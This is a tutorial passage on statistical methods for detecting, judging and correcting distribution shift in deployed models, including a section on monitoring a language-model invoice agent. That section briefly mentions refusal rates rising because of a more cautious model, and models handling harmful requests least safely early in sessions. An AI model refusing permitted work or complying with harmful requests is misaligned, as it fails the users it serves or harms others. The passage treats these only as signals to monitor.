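The training set is a poor reference for detecting a shift in a model's outputs. Models are usually more confident on examples they trained on, so their outputs in deployment differ from their outputs on the training set even when nothing has shifted. Held-out cases avoid this problem. Cases from the first weeks of use are better still, if someone has confirmed that the model was working well then.

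The reference should normally stay fixed. Suppose the share of hard cases at a clinic creeps up from 10% to 50%, one point a month. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one never has more than a one-point difference to detect, while the difference from the first month grows to 40 points. (With seasonal data, it makes more sense to compare this December with last December.)

A shorter window of recent cases reveals a shift sooner but gives a noisier estimate. If the share of hard cases jumps from 10% to 50% overnight, a seven-day window shows only about 16% after the first day, because six of its seven days came before the jump. A one-day window shows the full jump by then but may contain too few cases to distinguish it from chance. Running a short window for sudden faults and a long one for slow drift is a reasonable compromise, though it produces more false alarms.

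| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as a patient's age or an image's brightness | Immediately | Changes in the right answer |
| Internal representations, the numbers a network computes between input and output | Immediately | Differences the model never learned to represent |
| Outputs, including the model's confidence | Immediately | Mistakes that look like ordinary predictions |
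| Labels | Days or months later | Mistakes in cases that nobody checks |

Only labels show directly whether the model is wrong. The other signals are still worth watching because they arrive sooner and cost less.

The alarm threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a late one, which depends on what people will do when the alarm goes off. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding on the response before deployment, in a plan that states the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem.

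### Three two-sample tests

A two-sample test calculates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least as much as the two at hand.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks for a shift in one numeric feature at a time. For every value $z$, it compares the share of old cases at or below $z$ with the share of new cases, and takes the largest gap. Suppose 45% of the old patients are under 60, compared with 38% of the new ones, and no other age gives a larger gap. With 1,000 patients in each sample, gaps above about 6.1 points arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so this 7-point gap is significant. Testing 40 features this way would give two false alarms on average if nothing had shifted. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the tests, so each feature is tested at the 0.125% level.

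Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features relate to each other. If a software fault attaches every patient's blood test to the next patient's record, the distribution of each feature stays the same, even though every record now contains the wrong patient's results.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

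$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are old records and $Y$ and $Y'$ are new ones. If the average similarity is 0.50 among old records, 0.52 among new ones and 0.46 between old and new, the result is 0.10. To find out whether that is a lot, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates. If only 4 of 999 shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is $5/1000 = 0.5\%$. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so MMD becomes slow on large samples.

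The third method is a domain classifier, which is a model trained to tell old cases from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has shifted, it can only guess. On 1,000 held-out cases, half of them old and half new, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}} = 1.58 \text{ percentage points}.$$

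An accuracy of 55% is therefore $5/1.58 = 3.2$ standard errors above chance. Without a shift, an accuracy this high would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests.

If the classifier is right in a share $a$ of balanced cases, then the share of cases it labels "new" is $2a-1$ higher in the new data than in the old. At 55% accuracy, the difference is 10 points. At the specialist clinic from the first section, where the share of hard cases rose by 40 points, a classifier that labeled every hard case new would be 70% accurate. The size of the difference matters for large services, because with 100,000 held-out cases even 50.5% accuracy is 3.2 standard errors above chance. That result shows a real shift, but of only one point.

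The calculation can be wrong if the scans are dependent. If the 1,000 scans come from 200 patients with five scans each, and the correlation within patients is 0.5, the standard error is 2.7 points and 55% is only 1.8 standard errors above chance. The analyst also has to keep each patient's scans in the same half. Otherwise the classifier can recognise individual patients and separate old scans from new ones even if the population hasn't shifted.

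### What *Failing Loudly* found in 2018

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two collections of small images. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as added noise, rotated images and the removal of one class, and counted how often each method detected them at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 100 new cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
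| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on a compressed version of the image | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's own outputs, which any deployed classifier already produces, worked best. The domain classifier did badly on small samples because it has to learn the difference between training and deployment data from the same few cases. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were hard to detect in small samples. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected weak noise only 10% of the time.

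Two of the results show that a detected shift isn't necessarily a problem. In a collection of photographs of objects, the tests correctly detected that the new photographs showed the objects from different angles, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed to be IID. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

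Rabanser and colleagues suggested judging how harmful a shift is by labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. This requires far less labelling than checking every new case. But these cases are the most unusual, so the result can greatly overstate the error rate across all new cases.

The study used image data and tested each batch once. It listed detecting shifts in data that arrive continuously and depend on what came just before as an open problem. Later work has concentrated on this problem and on telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

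### Why a daily test misleads

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. A company that runs the test every day should expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year, with an even chance of at least one in the first two weeks. After a few, staff will probably start to ignore the alarm.

Repeating a test each day raises the chance of a false alarm, even if each test uses all the data so far instead of a fresh batch. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation of a standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate. When the test was run once, it kept to that rate at every sample size. When it was repeated as data arrived, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

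For a year of daily tests, the Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% significance level by 365. Either the shift then has to be almost twice as large for a daily test to detect it, or the sample has to be nearly four times as big. The correction also requires someone to decide in advance how often to test.

### Conformal test martingales

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a test that anyone can check at any time without inflating the false-alarm rate. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable:

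1. When a case arrives, give it a score, such as the size of the model's error.
2. Rank that score among all the scores so far. If it is among the largest 1%, the p-value is 0.01. Ties are broken at random.
3. Multiply the capital by a function of the p-value that averages 1, such as $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it.
4. Raise the alarm if the capital ever reaches a threshold $c$.

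If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair. A process like this capital, whose expected next value equals its current one, is called a martingale. Ville's inequality states that

$$\Pr(\text{capital ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

In a fair game, the probability that the capital ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. If it were higher, a tester who stopped as soon as the capital reached $c$ would have an expected capital of more than 1, which is impossible. With $c = 20$, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row at the start would raise the capital to 25 and set off the alarm.

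Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With a threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest. The delay fell to 29 with a score that ignored quality and measured only a wine's distance from the nearest training example. However, this score would also raise an alarm for unfamiliar wines whose quality the model predicts well.

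The method is slow to detect a late change because the tester's capital shrinks before the change, typically by about 18% per case with the bet above. At the start, the tester needs two p-values of 0.01 to reach 20. After 1,000 cases without a change, the tester would need about 120, and after 10,000, about 1,200.

One remedy, CUSUM, compares the current capital with its lowest value so far, so earlier losses no longer count. But this weakens the guarantee. A false alarm may be certain to happen eventually, although with a threshold of 10,000 the monitor runs for at least 10,000 cases on average before one, or 100 days at 100 cases a day. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) points out that a company can choose the threshold by simulation, because the p-values have a known distribution whenever the data are exchangeable.

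An average time to false alarm can also hide early alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately in half of all runs and after 20,000 cases in the other half has an average of 10,000 cases. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) construct a version that also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ cases to $m/10{,}000$. Another version, which keeps the original guarantee against ever raising a false alarm, starts a new bet at every case and gives each bet a share of the total weight. Its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, while the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to that time. In their simulation, the new version was about 350 times faster at detecting the changes that came latest in the run. The theory assumes independent observations.

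### What dependence does to the guarantee

Suppose a logging fault records every invoice twice. A single unusual invoice with a p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the capital by 25, so it can set off the alarm by itself. Dependence between successive cases has a similar effect, because one odd event produces a run of small p-values and the tester counts each as new evidence.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind on five real data streams, including electricity use, weather and traffic. The monitor watched the errors of a forecasting system that kept updating itself. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it should have raised an alarm in about 7 of 135 runs if the data had been exchangeable, but it raised one in all 135. On independent artificial data, the same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the software alone can't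 explain the result. The real streams may have contained real changes, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, isolates one cause. The system forecast the next 96 time steps at every step, so the correct answers for two successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. In simulations with no change in the data, 2 or 3 of 60 runs raised an alarm when each forecast had fresh answers, compared with 58 or 59 when the answers overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in these simulations, as long as the system wasn't learning at the same time. On the real streams, it reduced the share of runs with an alarm from about two thirds to about 4%.

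Spacing out the cases is therefore a sensible precaution, although it delays detection. Another is to run the monitor on data from a past period when the system worked well and count the alarms. If a company gets 30 alarms in such a year, its 5% guarantee doesn't hold.

Han, Li and colleagues also found that when a system keeps learning, its monitor can miss a lasting change. The system adapted within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer showed the change, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. If a deployed model updates itself, the monitor should also track the errors of a frozen copy.

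An automatic response to an alarm needs to be tested separately from the alarm itself. In Han and Qu's weather data, the alarms made the system adapt more aggressively, and at one event its error was 12 times that of a version without the response. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports the evidence but leaves the decision to retrain or recalibrate to the user.

### Out-of-distribution scores for single inputs

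The tests so far compare groups of cases, but sometimes a system has to decide about a single input, for example whether to send a scan to a doctor instead of classifying it. An OOD score is meant to measure how unusual that input is. Three scores are common, and all use numbers the classifier has already computed.

*Maximum softmax probability.* A classifier computes a number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

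$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The score is the largest probability the model assigns to any class, and it measures how clearly the model prefers that class to the others. A low score counts as suspicious.

The energy of an input with logits $z_j$ is $-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and a high value is suspicious. Unlike the softmax score, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same top probability as logits of 2 and 0, 88%, but their energies are −12.1 and −2.1, so the second input is more unusual by energy but not by softmax score.

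The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from the average for the nearest class, relative to the usual spread. A deviation of 5 is large for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 but small for one with a standard deviation of 10.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of this shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. A model can be unsure about an ordinary input, such as a blurred scan of a kind it saw often in training, and confident about something it has never seen. A classifier can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what a dog looks like, so it may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks.

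Their experiments support this. They trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because the model represented dogs much like cats. In larger models, using only the most informative parts of the representation raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But these parts differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, so nobody could have chosen them without knowing which kind would appear.

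A user mostly wants to know whether to trust the model's answer, which is a different question from whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect OOD inputs were worse at predicting mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores with separate thresholds, an OOD score for whether the input is familiar and another for whether the answer is likely to be right. This made classifiers more reliable when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but the OOD score added little when they were similar to it.

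Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so false alarms are also a problem, as in the screening example. If 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, only 14% of its flags are correct. The 80% is also uncertain because it comes from a test on a particular collection of unfamiliar inputs. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that such tests can't establish how accurate a detector will be on the inputs it receives in deployment.

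OOD scores are still useful as a low-compute filter for gross errors, such as a photograph of a cat in a queue of X-rays, but a low rate of flags is not evidence that the model's predictions are correct.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

If labels arrive eventually, a company can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raising an alarm only when the evidence shows that

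$$R_Q > R_P + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest increase in risk that the company will tolerate. The monitor computes an upper confidence bound on $R_P$ from held-out cases. As labels arrive from deployment, it updates a lower confidence bound on $R_Q$. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The bound on $R_Q$ is wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so checking it every day causes no extra false alarms.

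In the earlier example, a test on 10,000 cases gave an error rate of 5% with an upper bound of 6.4%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound for the clinic exceeds 11.4%. The clinic's true error rate is 17%, so a single test would need about 170 labelled cases to trigger the alarm, and a bound that holds at all times would need more. If the true rate were 12%, a single test would need about 11,000. The most harmful shifts are therefore the quickest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows the same for a related method.

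When data keep changing, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and 17% from then on, the average takes another 11,400 cases to reach 11.4%. The company should therefore start new tests regularly and allow for the extra false alarms.

How a shift looks is a poor guide to whether it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in three ways and found that only moving the digit to one side consistently harmed the classifier, although people would probably find those digits the easiest to read. They also ran conformal martingales on two slow drifts. Only one drift hurt the model, but the martingales' capital behaved much the same in both.

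A conformal martingale also can't detect a shift that happened before the first deployment case arrived, because the new cases all come from the same shifted distribution and are exchangeable with one another. Putting reference cases at the front of the stream helps, but with 100 of them the martingales in this experiment still missed the shift in most runs. *WATCH* (2025) reweights cases in the martingale to allow for covariate shift, so a change in the mix of inputs need not set off the alarm.

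### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels can take months to arrive, and a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. Several methods therefore estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as its accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident on average should be wrong about 10% of the time. A better version measures the error rate at each level of confidence on held-out cases, then weights those rates by how often each level occurs in the new cases. If the model is wrong on 2% of its confident answers and 32% of its unsure ones, and half of the clinic's cases get unsure answers, the estimated error rate is 17%, which is correct.

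This works if a given level of model confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as before, which is roughly true under covariate shift. The diagnostic test from an earlier section shows how it can fail. Its positive and negative results were each right 90% of the time in development, so the estimated error rate at the new clinic is 10%. That estimate is correct if the clinic's alarm rate is low because illness or positive readings are rarer, but if the cause is a faulty instrument, the true error rate is about 48%.

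Training a second model to predict the deployed model's mistakes has the same weakness, because it learns from old mistakes.

No cleverer method can solve this in general. Suppose a website's filter classifies every post correctly. A tenth of the posts are adverts for second-hand goods, which the site allows. On 1 June the site bans them, and users go on posting exactly as before. Compare two Junes:

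| | The rules stay the same | The site bans the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of posts | Same as in May | Same as in May |
| Filter's outputs | Same as in May | Same as in May |
| Filter's error rate | 0% | 10% |

A monitor without labels computes everything from the posts, including the filter's outputs, internal representations and confidence. The posts have the same distribution in both columns, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it detects the ban 5% of the time, however many posts it uses. Its estimate of the error rate also has the same distribution in both columns, so it can't be near 0% in one and near 10% in the other.

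This proves that no method can detect a pure concept shift from unlabelled inputs alone. Real changes often leave other traces, such as complaints from users or advertisers disguising their posts, but only labels are sure to reveal the change. Checking just 30 random posts against the current rules has a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

A few labels can also correct an automatic estimate. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of the invoice agent's payments and marks 2% as wrong. Staff check a random 300 of them. The grader marked 6 of these as wrong, and the staff confirm those 6 and find 3 more errors. The grader missed errors in 1% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is $2\% + 1\% = 3\%$. Its standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 for an estimate from the staff's 300 checks alone. This technique is called prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered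 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds it into a sequential test for harmful shifts. The staff have to choose the payments at random, for the same reason that the clinic needed confirmed diagnoses for some patients without alarms.

### What to track in a language-model agent

A language model takes text of any length, so it has no fixed list of input features to test. The company can create one by recording a few facts about each task.

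| Signal | A change in the invoice agent | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Requests to change bank details rise from 1% to 5% of the total | New suppliers, or attempted fraud |
| Tool calls | The agent looks up each supplier three times instead of once | A fault in the search tool, or a new model version |
| Refusals and requests for approval | The rate almost doubles | Different requests, or a more cautious model |
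| Corrections by staff | Staff reverse more payments | More mistakes, or more careful staff |

A language model can sort the requests into topics, but the company should keep the model's version and instructions the same throughout. Otherwise a change to either will look like a shift in the requests.

Overall rates can mislead because they also change with the mix of requests. Suppose the agent refuses 20% of requests to change bank details and 1% of everything else. If bank-detail requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall refusal rate rises from 1.2% to 2.0%, although the agent behaves as before. Refusal rates should therefore be tracked separately by topic. It also makes sense to track the start of a session separately, since the seven models Sun and colleagues tested handled harmful requests least safely at the start.

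A fixed set of test requests helps separate changes in the agent from changes in its users. The company could run the same 200 requests every week against a copy of its accounts. If the refusal rate rises on live requests but not on the test set, the live requests have probably changed. If it rises on both, the cause is more likely the model, its instructions or its tools. This check is especially useful when another company hosts the model and can update it. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the company should first run the set several times to measure normal variation.

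The steps within a session depend on one another, so the session is the right unit for any test. One agent stuck in a loop can make hundreds of identical tool calls, and a test that treats them as independent will report a large shift. Thresholds should also allow for normal week-to-week changes, which were considerable in OpenAI's ChatGPT data.

All of these signals are rates, and one forged invoice among 10,000 doesn't noticeably change them. The company can use them to detect a wave of fraud, but to stop a single forged invoice it has to check the payment itself.

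## Correcting or adapting the model after a shift

After an alarm, the company still has to repair the model. Whether a repair is sound depends on the type of shift and on the data the company can get.

| Data available | Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones | Importance weighting | The right answer for each input is unchanged, and the training distribution could have produced every new input |
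| The same, plus the model's error rates for each class | Label-shift correction | The inputs typical of each answer are unchanged |
| Old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones | Matching the two sets inside the model | Cases that look alike after matching have the same answer |
| Labelled cases from several sites, none from the new one | Invariant or worst-group training | The new site shares what the old ones have in common, or is a new mix of known groups |
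| Only the model and a stream of new inputs | Adaptation during use | Confident predictions are mostly right, and each batch is varied |
| New labelled cases | Retraining | The next cases will resemble the recent ones |

Only retraining needs labels from deployment. The other remedies replace those labels with assumptions that unlabelled data can't fully confirm.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

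Under covariate shift, $Q(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x)$, so the risk in deployment can be rewritten as an average over training cases:

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)\big].$$

The weight $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ is how many times as common an input $x$ is in deployment as in training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the use of these weights on training examples when fitting statistical models. The same weights can correct a test score.

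At the specialist clinic, where half the cases are hard instead of a tenth, the weights are $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ for easy cases and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for hard ones. A test on 10,000 old cases would typically contain 180 errors on easy cases and 320 on hard ones, so the weighted error rate is

$$\frac{180 \times 0.56 + 320 \times 5}{10{,}000} = 17\%,$$

which is the clinic's true rate, although nobody there has labelled a single case.

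The estimate is less precise than an ordinary one because it depends mostly on the 1,000 hard cases. The usual formula for the effective sample size of weighted data gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.9 \times 0.56^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2} \approx 3{,}600.$$

At a 17% error rate, 3,600 independent cases would give a 95% margin of 1.2 points. The true margin is about 1.7 points, because the formula does not account for errors being concentrated among the cases with large weights.

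In practice, a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new cases can estimate the weights, since its odds that a case is new are an estimate of $w$. Five sixths of the hard cases in such a mixture are new, which gives odds of 5 to 1. But small errors matter when the two sets differ a lot. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, while 99% gives a weight of 99, so a one-point error can roughly double a case's weight. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, warn that weights from such a classifier are not guaranteed to be correct. They add that a biased but stable unweighted model may be preferable to an unbiased one with high variance.

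Weighting also isn't always needed for training. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why with a model that predicts probabilities. For each input, the expected log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. If some setting of the model does this for every input, that setting has the lowest risk under any mix of inputs, and weighting only adds noise. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to predict the true probabilities everywhere. For example, a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so it should fit best where deployment cases are common. Large neural networks are flexible enough that weighting their training may do little, but their test scores still need the weights.

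### When the new inputs lie outside the training support

Weighting fails for inputs that never occur in training, since there are no old cases to weight. Suppose 5% of the clinic's scans come from a new type of scanner and the rest are half easy and half hard. The old data determine the error rate on the other 95%, but the error rate on the new scanner's images could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 21%. The correct weights would average 0.95 instead of 1, which would reveal the problem, but software that rescales them to average 1 hides it.

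Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that the covariate shift assumption guarantees very little by itself. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment data contain only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point's label changes, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets cover the line almost identically. Yet a simple cut-off rule that fits the training data gets almost every deployment case wrong. Giving each point a tiny probability of appearing in the other set wouldn't help, because a training sample would almost never include an even-numbered point.

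They also describe two tasks whose training data look the same, but weighting greatly improves the model on one and greatly harms it on the other. The company should therefore compare the old and weighted models on some labelled cases from deployment before replacing the old one.

### Label-shift correction from the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the model's error rates for each class do too. Lipton and colleagues use this to estimate how common each class has become, using only the model's predictions on new cases and its confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for each true class.

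Take the diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which raised an alarm for 11.6% of patients at the new clinic. If $q$ is the share of patients who are ill, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.116 \\ 0.884 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} q \\ 1-q \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.116 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 2\%.$$

The clinic can now multiply the test's odds of illness by 1/49, as in the earlier example, without retraining. If it prefers to retrain, it can give ill patients in the balanced training data a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ and healthy ones a weight of $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$. With more classes, the same calculation has one equation for each class.

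The method assumes that the shift is a label shift, that every class in deployment also occurs in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible here if the test raises alarms equally often for ill and healthy patients, and the estimate is already unreliable when the two alarm rates are close. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the denominator would be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the same sampling error in the alarm rate would cause eight times the error in $q$.

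Even with a good test, small errors matter when illness is rare. With 1,000 patients, chance variation in the alarm rate gives the 2% estimate a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate at the clinic were 11% instead of 10%, the true share of ill patients would be 0.8%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero because a negative weight would reward the model for mistakes. But an alarm rate far below 10% in a large sample would mean the label-shift assumption is wrong, because this test should raise alarms for 10% of patients even if everyone is healthy.

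An alarm rate within the possible range can't show whether the assumption holds. If the instrument were faulty, as in the earlier table, the correction would still estimate that 2% of patients are ill when half of them are. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old cases and comparing their inputs with the new ones, which uses more information than the alarm rate alone. If the two still differ by more than chance would explain, something other than the label frequencies has changed. They also recommend correcting only when a shift is likely, because otherwise the correction can damage the model.

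A rare disease may never be the model's top answer, which makes the confusion matrix impossible to invert. Using the model's probabilities instead of its top answers often solves this, and merging classes can also help. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a version that pulls the weights towards 1 to limit their variance, and another that estimates the class frequencies by maximum likelihood.

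### The bound behind domain adaptation

Often nobody knows which type of shift has occurred. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound for classifiers that doesn't require the labelling rule to stay the same. Leaving out sampling error, it is

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + D + \lambda.$$

$R_P(h)$ is the error rate on the training distribution. $D$ measures how different the inputs are, as far as models of this kind can tell:

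$$D = \max_{h,h'} \big|\Pr_P(h \ne h') - \Pr_Q(h \ne h')\big|.$$

The divergence term is the largest change, between $P$ and $Q$, in how often any two candidate models disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_P(h) + R_Q(h)$ among the candidates. If no candidate does well on both distributions, $\lambda$ is large and training on $P$ can't be expected to produce a good model for $Q$.

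To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest combined error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a case from $Q$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q(h \ne h^*)$. The probability that they disagree is at most $D$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$. On $P$, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P(h \ne h^*) \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. The bound follows because $R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*) = \lambda$.

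In the running example, $R_P$ is 5%. If some pair of candidate models disagrees exactly on the hard cases, $D$ is 40 points, because the share of those cases rises by that much. The bound is then at least 45%, while the true error rate is 17%. Allowing for sampling error loosens the bound further, by an amount that depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the candidate models can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution, this allowance adds about 20 points. The bound is therefore useful for understanding what can go wrong, but rarely for certifying a deployment.

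A company can estimate $D$ from unlabelled cases alone, for example with a domain classifier, but it needs labels from deployment to estimate $\lambda$.

### Why matching the inputs can fail

The bound inspired a popular family of methods meant to reduce $D$ by changing the model's internal representation. One network learns features that predict the old labels, while a second learns to distinguish old cases from new ones using those features. The first network also learns to make the second one fail. If it succeeds, the features have the same distribution for old and new inputs.

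*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can fail completely. The old inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the new ones are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The right answer is "yes" between −½ and 1½ and "no" elsewhere, so one simple rule is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But "yes" is now correct for the upper half of the old inputs and the lower half of the new ones. Any rule that is right about an old case is wrong about a new case at the same point, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Matching reduced $D$ to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

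A change in how common each label is causes a similar problem. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that matching the features also forces the model to predict each label at the same rate in both sets. If half the patients are ill in training and 2% are ill at the clinic, the error rates on the two sets must then add up to at least 48 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls these methods fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ. Zhao and colleagues recommend aligning the label distributions as well. Even then, matching can pair cases with opposite labels, as in the first example, where both labels were equally common in both sets.

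### Invariant and worst-group training

A developer who can't get data from the new site may still have labelled data from several old ones. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses these to look for features that predict the label in the same way at every site. Suppose a mark on a scan indicates illness correctly 95% of the time at one hospital and 75% at another, while a visible lesion does so 80% of the time at both. A model trained on equal data from each hospital and limited to one sign would use the mark, which is right 85% of the time on average. IRM should use the lesion because its meaning doesn't vary. If the mark is right only 40% of the time at a third hospital and the lesion is still right 80% of the time, using the lesion doubles the accuracy. But if the mark had been equally accurate at the first two hospitals, the developer couldn't have learned from their data that it was unreliable.

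Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) doesn't look for stable features. It trains the model to minimise the error rate of the group on which it does worst. If the new site is only a new mix of the same groups, its overall error rate is an average of the group rates and can't exceed the highest of them. Compare the model from the running example with one that is better on hard cases and worse on easy ones:

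| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Training mix (10% hard) | Clinic (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 32% | 5% | 17% |
| Worst-group training | 6% | 18% | 7.2% | 12% |

The second model is better once more than 22% of cases are hard, and its error rate can't exceed 18% whatever the mix of cases. Below 22%, the company would be accepting a higher error rate for protection it doesn't need.

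### What DomainBed found

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new domains. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several domains such as photographs and cartoons. The comparison used 45,900 neural networks, each tested on a domain held out from training, and every method got the same number of tuning attempts.

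The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains, depending on which data the researchers used to choose each method's settings:

| Method | Validation cases from the training domains | Each training domain held out in turn | Validation cases from the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
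| CORAL (matches the mean and covariance of the features) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Ordinary training also did better than earlier publications had reported, probably because the pair used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned carefully. They accept that other methods might improve with the same care.

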